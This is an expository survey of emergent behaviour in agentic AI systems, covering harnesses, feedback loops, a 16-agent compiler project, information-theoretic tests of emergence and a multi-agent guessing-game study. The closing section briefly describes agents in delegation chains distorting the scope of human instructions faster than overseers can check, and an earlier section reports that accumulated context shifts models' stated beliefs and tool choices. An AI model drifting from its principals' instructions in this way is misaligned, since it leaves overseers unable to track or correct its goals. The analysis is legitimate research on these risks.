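# Emergent behaviour in agentic AI systems: how it arises between people, agents and environments, and how it is modelled

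## What is an agentic system, and where do its parts influence one another?

An agentic AI system consists of one or more AI agents, the people who direct them and the environment they act on. Each agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and some memory, so that it can work on a task over many steps. Companies and researchers use such systems for programming, customer service, data analysis and scientific work. Sometimes a whole system behaves in a way that none of its agents does when tested alone. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, and they need separate tests to establish when it is present.

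### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a mathematical function that turns text into more text. Training sets its weights, the fixed numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it responds. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which together with the weights make up the model internals. The context is all the input the model receives before its next output, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and the results of tools.

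The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, that takes a prompt $p$, returns an answer $a$, and keeps no memory between calls. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because its software includes the earlier turns in each new prompt.

Engineers call that software the harness, and van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness. A coding agent's harness, for example, assembles a context from the task, a list of available tools and the record so far. If the model outputs a request to run the project's tests, the harness detects the request, runs the tests and adds the result to the context, such as three failures and their error messages. The model uses this longer context to produce its next output, perhaps an edit to the faulty file, and the cycle repeats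 until a stopping rule ends it. Tools do nothing until something invokes them, but they limit both what the agent can do and what it can find out.

Contexts have a maximum length, and long ones take a lot of computation to process, so harnesses also store material outside them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of memory into three processes: formation (selecting what to keep from tool results, plans and reasoning), evolution (merging entries, resolving conflicts and discarding entries of little use) and retrieval (selecting what is relevant to the current step). The store may be a plain text file or a database. An engineer could instead retrain the model's weights on each new experience, but van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications. In practice, most of what an agent retains from its past therefore reaches the model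 through the context.

Many agents in earlier AI research had explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer could inspect. The agent in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) instead has a frozen language model and an opaque context window, so nobody can inspect its commitments and apply rules of inference to them.

An agent's performance depends a good deal on its harness, the software around the model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which developers changed only the harness and kept the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the spread among six leading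 models under a single standard harness, which was within 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues also treat recovery from errors as a property of the harness rather than the model. That seems too strong, because even when a harness delivers an error message promptly, the model's response still depends on its weights.

### The three interfaces

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) include a diagram of an agentic system in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. A human user supplies the initial task, clarifies it when necessary and approves actions that need permission. The agents, each a model with tools, pass one another information and divide the task into subtasks. The environment around them consists of computers, other people, other agents and other agentic systems.

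These parts influence one another at three interfaces. Humans give agents instructions and approvals, and agents return questions and results. Agents send each other messages, delegate subtasks to each other, and sometimes compete, for instance over limited computing power. Agents also act on the environment and receive observations from it.

A software project from early 2026 involved all three. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and this one had to handle the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working kernel for three processor families, with some help from an existing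 compiler for one early stage of start-up.

Carlini began with a prompt that described the problem and asked each agent to break it into small pieces, keep track of its work and carry on. After that he gave few direct instructions, but he watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Influence between him and the agents therefore ran both ways, because their errors led him to write tests that changed what they did next.

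The agents had no coordinator and could not send messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The agents therefore influenced one another only through shared files, which are part of the environment. This is still an agent-agent interface, because the term covers any channel through which one agent's output becomes another's input.

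The agents interacted with their environment by editing code, running it and reading the results. Carlini spent most of his effort on this interface. He kept the test output to a few lines so that it would not fill up the context, and he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours on testing.

For a long time, hundreds of separate tests were failing, and each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel, however, was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini changed how the agents affected one another by changing part of their environment, the test setup. An established compiler, GCC, now built most of the kernel, and the agents' compiler built only a random selection of files. If the kernel then failed, the fault was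 in that selection, so different agents could work on different bugs in different files. His account is a before-and-after comparison from a single project, not a controlled one, but it is hard to see what else could have allowed the agents to make progress again.

### The system as a loop

The same structure fits into three lines of notation, which combine those of Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Number the agents $i = 1, \dots, N$ and the steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$:

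$$c_t^i = C_i(s_t, h_t^i, m_t^i, q_t)$$

$$a_t^i \sim \pi_{\theta_i}(\cdot \mid c_t^i)$$

$$s_{t+1} \sim \Psi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$$

In the first line, agent $i$'s harness $C_i$ builds a context $c_t^i$ from what the agent can observe of the environment's state $s_t$, the messages and other history visible to it ($h_t^i$), the memory it retrieves ($m_t^i$) and the person's instructions ($q_t$). In the second line, the agent samples an action from its policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given that context; $\theta_i$ denotes the model's weights. In the third line, the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the agents' actions and possibly chance.

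The cycle then repeats, with the new state entering the next context of every agent that can observe it. One agent's action at step $t$ can therefore alter another's at step $t+1$ even if the two never exchange a message. Hu and colleagues normally hold the instructions fixed during a task. The time index on $q_t$ allows the instructions to change, as when someone like Carlini reads the results and changes what he asks for.

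The agents can all be the same model. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which presents a training method for groups of agents, allows for the case $\theta_1 = \dots = \theta_N$, where all agents share one set of weights and only their role prompts differ. The compiler team worked in the same way, with one agent assigned to merge duplicate code, another to make the compiler faster, and another to write documentation.

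The weights $\theta_i$ have no time index because nothing in the loop changes them. The agent's behaviour can still change, because a fixed function can give different outputs for different inputs. For example, an agent will probably stop if it reads "all tests passed" and keep editing if it reads "three tests failed".

Text that accumulates in a model's context can also change the beliefs it states and the actions it takes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model questions, gave it an activity that filled its context, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 24.9%. They also set tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. On these tasks, the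 shift was 40.6% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude, whose actions therefore changed more than its stated beliefs.

A model can also shift without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political questions after only reading texts from the opposing side. When GPT-5 did its own web research, its stated beliefs shifted by only 1.7%, but its choice of tools shifted by 9.9%. The sizes of these effects are specific to particular 2025 models and to contested questions. For the safety part of the debates, Geng and colleagues deliberately picked queries that one model accepted and the other refused. They did not examine the models' internals, so "belief" here means only an answer or a choice of tool. Still, the experiment establishes that context alone can change both what a model writes and which actions it takes.

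### Amplifying and damping feedback

In a feedback loop, an agent's output affects its own later input or that of another part of the system. Each pass through the loop can shrink or enlarge a small disturbance. Maruyama observed in *The Second Cybernetics* (1963) that researchers had concentrated on loops that counteract deviations, as a thermostat does, and had paid less attention to loops that amplify them.

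Suppose several agents share a file of notes that contains some errors. In each round they copy some of the errors into new entries and correct others. If every round multiplies the number of errors by a constant factor $g$, then $x_0$ initial errors become $x_t = g^t x_0$ after $t$ rounds.

| Rounds | Size if $g = 0.8$ | Size if $g = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |
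| 20 | 0.01 | 38.34 |

A deviation multiplied by 0.8 each round shrinks to about a ninth of its original size after ten rounds, while one multiplied by 1.2 grows to about 6.2 times its original size. The two systems look similar after one round, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

The factor also depends on the whole loop. Suppose one agent writes entries and turns every 100 errors into 150, while a second agent reviews the entries and removes 20% of the errors. The reviewer would do well if tested alone, but the loop multiplies errors by $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ on each pass, so they accumulate. If the reviewer removed half the errors, the factor would be 0.75 and the errors would die out.

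How much a fault grows also depends on how long its correction takes. Zhang and colleagues define control lag as the number of steps between when a fault is detected and when the correction reaches the model. If a loop multiplies a fault by 1.2 at each step, a lag of five steps lets the fault grow to about two and a half times its size before the correction arrives.

Late in the compiler project, when new features had begun to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks as a damping link of this kind. They blocked changes that damaged existing code. The checks helped, but as the compiler neared the limits of what the model could do, new features and fixes still frequently broke things that had worked.

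A constant factor is a simplification. Errors cannot fill more than the whole file, and people or agents may check more carefully once they notice a problem, which changes the factor. The calculation is most useful for small deviations, where it shows whether a loop tends to correct them or let them grow.

### Where the systems view comes from

The study of such loops is much older than language models. In 1948, Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby wrote its first textbook in 1956, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy's general system theory (1968) looked for principles that hold for many kinds of systems, including living ones. Miehling and colleagues draw on all three when they describe systems theory as the study of "how complex wholes emerge from the interactions of their constituent parts". They argue that AI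 research should adopt this view because focusing on single models leads researchers to underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of agentic systems, which may have more agency than any of their parts.

Whoever models a system decides where it ends. Ashby, quoted in *Introducing cybernetics*, defines a system as "any set of variables" that the observer selects, and a single real thing, such as the company IBM, can be countless different systems. A model that explains why the compiler agents overwrote one another's work must include the agents and the shared code, and one that explains how the tests developed over the two weeks must also include Carlini. Miehling and colleagues treat the environment as external to the agentic system, but a model without the shared code would omit the loop through which the agents affected one another.

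Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, points out that the boundary between an agent and its environment is tricky to define because agents can extend their cognition into their environment. For example, the compiler agents began every new session without any context and kept progress files in the shared project. Each file was a memory for the agent that wrote it, a message to the other agents and part of the environment.

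In any system of this kind, how does interaction among people, agents and their environment produce behaviour that no agent shows alone? And at what level must one study that behaviour: the internals of each model, the conduct of each agent, or the system as a whole?

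## When does a system's behaviour count as emergent?

Almost any agentic system is emergent in the loosest sense of the word. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it and its parts cannot. A circle, for example, consists of points, none of which is circular. Any division of labour among agents qualifies, because it requires more than one agent. But filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that none of their parts have, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), so this sense excludes very little.

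### Weak emergence, strong emergence and surprise

Bedau's earlier paper *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines a narrower sense. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions is to simulate the system step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps, then settles into an area of 51 by 109 cells. The rule and the starting pattern determine that outcome, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find it is to run the game.

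Weakly emergent behaviour is therefore predictable in principle, and people can find regularities in it by watching many runs. Bedau's example is the proportion of random starting patterns that soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid.

Agentic systems probably meet this definition. Nobody has a formula that would have predicted the final state of Carlini's compiler project without running the project. But the same is true of a single agent on a long task, and even of a single model writing one long answer. Weak emergence depends on whether the outcome can be predicted without running the system, so it does not separate the effects of interaction from the complexity of one agent.

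Chalmers defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from lower-level facts, and he thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Bedau finds the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in current science. Nothing known about agentic systems requires it either, because a model's output follows from its weights, its context and a random draw, and harnesses and tools are ordinary software.

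Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" differently from Bedau, to mean phenomena that are unexpected given the lower-level principles. This definition makes emergence depend on the observer. An engineer who has watched 16 agents overwrite each other's fixes will expect it the next time, although the system has not changed. Surprise is therefore a poor test of whether interaction caused a behaviour, though it is a good reason to investigate the system.

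Much of this discussion goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's article *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate, and nobody observes inversion at a measurable rate in the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride, although the same quantum mechanics applies to all three. Physicists also took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed. By analogy, someone who knew everything about one model could still have a great deal to learn about a population of them, though how much is an empirical question that physics cannot settle.

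Writers on language models often use "emergent" in another sense. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 to call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the literature that followed. Wei and colleagues cited Anderson, but they compared one model with another. An agent can gain an emergent ability in this sense without any interaction, when its developer swaps in a larger model. Judging whether an agentic system's behaviour is emergent requires comparing the whole system with its parts.

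### Comparing the whole with its parts

Computer scientists had formal versions of that comparison before language models became agents. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, build on a definition that takes the set of all states the interacting system can reach and removes every state that one could assemble from the agents' separate behaviours:

$$L_\xi = L_{\text{whole}} - L_{\text{sum}}$$

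Whatever remains is emergent. Nobody can compute $L_{\text{sum}}$ for a sizeable system, because it contains every combination of the individual agents' states, so Szabo and colleagues instead measure how strongly the agents interact in each state.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a pass-or-fail specification $\mathcal{F}$ instead. If $\pi_i$ is the behaviour of agent $i$ and $\pi$ the behaviour of all of them together, the system has an emergent property when

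$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N)$$

Altmann and colleagues count behaviour as emergent when the group fails although every agent passes alone, or passes although at least one agent fails alone. One of their test cases is a small grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where each of two agents has to reach a target on the other side. An agent alone can walk straight through, but two agents that plan their routes separately both need the same gap. Altmann and colleagues report that such conflicts reduce performance and cause potentially dangerous failures.

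This comes close to the sense that matters most for agentic systems, in which the behaviour has to arise from interaction. However, a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how much combining the agents contributes, and it works only where someone has written down what counts as passing.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Riedl and Rosas propose a more recent, quantitative criterion in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about a relevant outcome that no part carries alone. They contrast this with the "emergent abilities" of models as they grow, which can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score a test. They apply the criterion at several scales, including components inside one model and human-AI pairs.

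Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, and it is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Suppose two agents, with states $X_1$ and $X_2$, are trying to find out whether a server has failed (the outcome $Y$). If both have read the same log, they hold redundant information. If only one has read a temperature sensor, that agent's information is unique. If one holds an encrypted status message and the other holds the key, they hold synergistic information, or synergy, because they can learn what the message says only by combining what they have.

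Williams and Beer showed in 2010 how to split the total into these pieces, a method called partial information decomposition. With two sources there are four pieces:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Each agent alone has access to the redundant information and its own unique information, so $I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$. That makes three equations with four unknowns, and the mathematics does not supply a fourth. Researchers have to add a definition of one piece. A common choice, the minimum mutual information rule, sets redundancy equal to whatever the less informative source knows:

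$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

### Three tests

Riedl and Rosas apply this to a system that changes over time by asking what can be predicted about its future from its present state. Let $X_{k,t}$ be the state of agent $k$ at time $t$, let $X_t$ be the states of all the agents, and let $\ell$ be the number of steps to look ahead. A macro variable $V_t$ is a quantity calculated from all the agents' states, such as their average opinion or total error.

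The **emergence capacity** test measures how much synergy the present states of each pair of agents $i$ and $j$ carry about their joint future, $(X_{i,t+\ell}, X_{j,t+\ell})$. The system's score is the median over all pairs. The test needs no macro variable, but it misses synergy that involves three or more agents at once.

**Unique information.** A macro variable passes if it predicts something about the system's future that no individual agent's state predicts:

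$$\text{Un}(V_t; X_{t+\ell} \mid X_t) > 0$$

The test compares $V_t$ with the agents one at a time. Their states together determine $V_t$, so nothing could be unique to it if it were compared with all of them at once. Riedl and Rosas consider this test the most rigorous way to identify an emergent feature, but it requires the full statistics of how every agent behaves.

**Practical criterion.** This test asks how well the macro variable predicts its own future and subtracts what each of the $n$ agents predicts about it:

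$$\text{score} = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \big[\, I(X_{1,t};V_{t+\ell}) + \dots + I(X_{n,t};V_{t+\ell}) \,\big]$$

The two-agent case shows why a positive value indicates synergy. $V_t$ is calculated from the two agents' states, so it cannot contain more information about the future than those states contain together. The first term is therefore at most $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$. The sum in brackets equals $2\,\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2$, so the score is at most $\text{Syn} - \text{Red}$ and can be positive only if synergy exceeds redundancy.

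Now suppose that two agents each hold a bit, 0 or 1, and that the bits are fair and independent. Let $V$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and suppose that $V$ stays the same from one step to the next. Knowing $V$ now gives 1 bit of information about $V$ at the next step. Knowing only one agent's bit gives none, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it. The score is $1 - (0 + 0) = +1$.

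If the two agents are instead exact copies that keep the same random bit, and the macro variable $V$ is that bit, $V$ again predicts its own future perfectly. But each agent alone also predicts $V$'s future perfectly, so the score is $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$.

The two cases can occur together. Suppose two agents each have two bits. They share the first bit, and the exclusive-or of their second bits persists. $V$ records the shared bit and the exclusive-or.

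| Two agents | $V$ predicts its own future | Each agent predicts | Score | Actual synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 | 1 bit |
| Exact copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 | 0 bits |
| Both at once | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The combined case has as much synergy as the first, but the score no longer shows it because the formula counts the shared bit once and subtracts it twice. With ten agents, the formula would subtract the shared bit ten times, giving a score of $2 - 10 = -8$ even though the ten private bits still carried one bit of synergy. A negative score is therefore inconclusive. This matters particularly for teams of language-model agents, which are often copies of one model that have read much the same context.

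### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl had already tried two of these tests in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Ten agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round all the agents received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". They could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others there were.

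Agents that all follow the same strategy usually get stuck when their guesses must add up to a target. With ten agents and a target of 128, the total is 120 if everyone guesses 12 and 130 if everyone moves to 13, so the group can swing between the two for ever. To reach 128, some agents have to behave differently from the rest, for example with eight guessing 13 and two staying at 12.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. All three included advice to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The Plain prompt added nothing else. The Persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a name, job and personality. The ToM prompt, named after "theory of mind" (the ability to reason about what others think), used the same personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them. The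 macro variable was the group's error, the difference between its total and the target.

Riedl found synergy in the pooled data with both tests, but the amounts were hard to detect in individual groups. Tested individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. About 32% passed the test for emergence capacity. The table gives the results by prompt. Except in the first row, the numbers are p-values, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

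| Measurement | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Emergence capacity with finer data, linear trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity with finer data, simple binary search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

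The agents' guesses carried clear information about where the group was heading only under the ToM prompt. Riedl interprets this as alignment on a shared goal. Pairs of agents already carried nearly all of this information, and adding a third contributed little. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and more still under the ToM prompt. One agent explained its choice of a middle number by its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". Which personas a group contained made no detectable difference.

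The last two rows of the table show that the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Both rows use the same groups and the same test, with guesses sorted into three levels instead of the two used in the main analysis. They differ only in what Riedl subtracted as the behaviour to expect without coordination. When he removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, the Plain and Persona groups showed synergy and the ToM groups did not. When he instead removed the behaviour of a simple program that performs binary search, only the ToM groups showed synergy. Riedl considers the binary-search baseline stricter because it removes patterns that agents would produce by following the feedback independently. On that reading, only the ToM groups coordinated, and much of the synergy in the other groups came from ten agents reacting separately to the same message. The practical criterion was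 more stable and stayed positive overall with either baseline.

GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts. In a regression on individual groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. Since redundancy here means that agents respond to the same goal, this suggests that a group's members need to share a goal so that their contributions add up to the target, and to contribute different things so that they don't all overshoot together.

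That finding is plausible but not yet secure. Riedl randomly assigned the prompts, but he could not assign synergy or redundancy. Unsuccessful groups play for longer and have more time to develop both, so he measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds and statistically adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished earlier. He also tested whether the ToM prompt improved success by increasing synergy, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). All of these results come from one game that was well suited to producing synergy.

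Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups solved the task 60% of the time under the Plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% under the ToM prompt. Groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B solved it 11%, 14% and 5.5% of the time, and most kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents instead got stuck in a loop. They would notice that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, look for a whole number in between, reread the instructions and start again. Such contradictory feedback arises only when other players change their guesses, so a lone player would never see it. Riedl made the agents more reliable by adding a line to the prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

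### What a positive score does not establish

Riedl and Rosas state that the theory does not determine the choice of parts, outcome, timescale or redundancy measure. These choices can change the answer even in a system as small as an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if two fair, independent input bits are both 1. The inputs together carry 0.811 bits of information about the output, and each alone carries 0.311. Under the minimum mutual information rule, redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is the remaining 0.5. For the same gate, Riedl and Rosas use another measure of synergy, the most information one could reveal about the output without disclosing anything about either input separately, and get 0.311 bits.

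The choice of macro variable can matter even more. Suppose two agents each toss a coin once and then repeat the result forever, with no contact between them. Whether their results match never changes, and across many such pairs, one agent's result alone gives no information about whether they match. The practical score is +1, as in the earlier example, even though the agents never interact, because all the synergy comes from choosing to track the exclusive-or of their results.

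Emergence capacity has a similar weakness. Each of these agents carries one bit about the pair's joint future, and together they carry two. The minimum mutual information rule counts one bit as redundant, even though the agents have nothing in common, and so gives one bit of synergy. The measure Riedl used for his main results gives the same result here. A measure that counts each agent's bit as unique gives zero synergy. This may be one reason his emergence-capacity results depended so heavily on which baseline he subtracted.

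Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive practical score may reflect the macro variable when the individual terms are close to zero, and that joint patterns in behaviour do not prove that a joint mechanism produced them. They treat synergy as necessary for emergence, but the two coins show that it is not sufficient if emergent behaviour has to arise from interaction.

A good macro variable is hard to choose outside a game with a target. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes emergence as the appearance of higher-level properties that a few effective variables can capture in place of a detailed account of the mechanism. For the guessing game, the group's error is an obvious candidate. For Carlini's compiler team, one could track the number of passing tests, the rate of conflicting edits or the share of work that agents duplicated, and whether the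 team's behaviour counts as emergent might depend on which is chosen.

The number of pieces in the decomposition also grows quickly as sources are added. There are 4 for two sources, 18 for three, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six, and Riedl and Rosas regard the full calculation as intractable from six sources onwards. Researchers who study larger groups have to examine pairs or triplets, or use summary scores, so they can miss patterns that involve many agents at once. The estimates need far more data than sixteen agents would provide in a single two-week run, and they tend to be too high in small samples.

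Finally, a positive synergy score does not mean that the behaviour is unpredictable or that the parts cannot explain it. The exclusive-or of two bits has the highest possible synergy, yet anyone who knows both bits can work it out at once. Chalmers uses this operation as an example of something that is not emergent, because its properties follow so obviously from those of its parts. Conversely, two programs that run the same Game of Life pattern are fully redundant, but an observer may still have to run the game to learn how it ends. Synergy concerns what an observer can learn from the parts separately, while Bedau's weak emergence concerns how hard it is to derive the outcome from all of them together. Riedl notes that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought either, since very simple learning agents can produce it.

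To show that behaviour arises from interaction, researchers need to compare the system with a version in which the same agents cannot affect one another. In the guessing game, they could give each agent recorded feedback from another group's game. The agents would still see a plausible series of "too high" and "too low", but their guesses would no longer affect the feedback anyone received. Any synergy that remained would have come from something other than the agents' influence on one another.

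## Can a system do what none of its agents can?

Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research argue that fairly simple agents that interact with tools, people and one another can together have abilities that each of them lacks. They define agency and propose three mechanisms, but report no experiments. Other researchers have since compared teams of agents with single agents on equal computing budgets. In one comparison, teams' results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent's, depending on the task.

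### Functional agency

Miehling and colleagues start from a definition by Kentonn and colleagues (2023), in which agents are systems that would change their policy if they knew that their decisions influenced the world differently. From this they derive three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system must use information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective (action generation), represent how actions relate to outcomes (an outcome model), and adjust its behaviour to maintain its performance when that relation changes (adaptation). A system can meet all three without choosing its own goals, because the conditions cover only how it pursues a goal it already has.

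Each condition comes in degrees:

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

A reactive system responds only to what it senses now, a stateful one keeps a summary of its situation, and an epistemic one draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs. The levels of outcome model come from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Association is knowing what tends to occur together, intervention is knowing what an action would cause, and counterfactual reasoning is working out what would have happened after a different action. Adaptation is contextual if the system adjusts without changing its parameters, parametric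 if it updates them, and reflective if it can rethink its whole approach. A thermostat has no functional agency, because it would keep switching at the same temperatures even if the heater began to cool the room.

Miehling and colleagues claim that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even if its components do not. For example, a language model that has learned only associations could use a code-running tool and a notes file to try a change, observe the effect and record it, so that the combined system does something close to intervention. However, they graded their five examples by judgement and give no procedure for grading a new system, so nobody can check directly whether a team has more functional agency than its members. Later experiments measure success at tasks instead.

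### Three proposed mechanisms

The first mechanism is that acting on an environment improves an agent's representations. Miehling and colleagues take this idea from developmental psychology. A child learns what "round" means because the curve it sees, the smooth surface it feels and the movement of tracing the shape occur together. Their evidence from AI is that some models learn better from combined text and images, and that AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In both cases the improvement came from training that changed the model's weights, whereas most deployed agents work with fixed weights.

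Miehling and colleagues also propose that causal models can arise from minimising prediction error. One theory in neuroscience holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and responds to errors either by revising its model or by acting to make the prediction come true. Action is essential for learning what causes what. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but someone has to move the needle by hand to find out that it does not cause one. Agents can already run code and carry out experiments, but Miehling and colleagues knew of no agentic system that explicitly used this kind of predictive processing, so the mechanism they proposed was an analogy with the brain.

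The last mechanism is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. People can notice mistakes by comparing a decision with their confidence in it, and they calibrate that confidence against other people's. Miehling and colleagues suggest that agents could do the same by telling each other how sure they are. They had not tested this, and related evidence is discouraging. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that self-organising teams of language models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told who the expert was. The agents compromised between their views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse, though compromising made the teams more robust to adversarial input.

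Miehling and colleagues thought such mechanisms mattered partly because the models of early 2025 were poor at reasoning about causes and at assessing their own knowledge. The point about causes no longer describes agents well. By late 2026, agents built on a fairly small model could work for 12 hours on a formal proof or a piece of GPU software, changing their solution and using the measured effect to decide what to try next. In practice, this is causal intervention, whatever the model represents internally. Van Duijn and colleagues still list evidence both for and against language models having internal world models.

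Self-monitoring remains less reliable. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for part of the DeepSeek-V3 language model. A lone agent changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change had mattered, and it gave up on the processor's fastest but most difficult instructions. A supervising agent then added a "Disciplinarian", which blocked any version without those instructions and allowed only one change at a time. The next team produced the first correct kernel that used them, although at first it ran less than half as fast as the old one. The system detected an error because one agent inspected another's work, with no exchange of confidence estimates. This is only one case, but it supports Miehling and colleagues' general claim better than their own third mechanism does.

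### Chains of subgoals

Miehling and colleagues also describe a simple way for a system to acquire goals. A person gives a task to one agent, which breaks it up and assigns a part to a second agent. Each agent chooses only how to pursue the goal it received, but the pair has also chosen a goal, because the first agent decided what the second would aim for.

A lone agent also divides its work into steps, but it normally has the original instructions in its context along with the current step, whereas a worker in a team may receive only the step. In the coding teams that Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built for *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, for instance, workers never saw the full task description. If the lead agent in such a team misstates what the person wanted, its workers have no way to notice.

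Adding agents can lengthen the chain of subgoals, and the original instructions constrain each new subgoal less than the one before. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a classification of failures, lists "scope distortion" as one way delegation goes wrong. These systems run too fast for people to check every subgoal, and an agent assigned to check them would itself need monitoring. Miehling and colleagues leave open which arrangement would work best.

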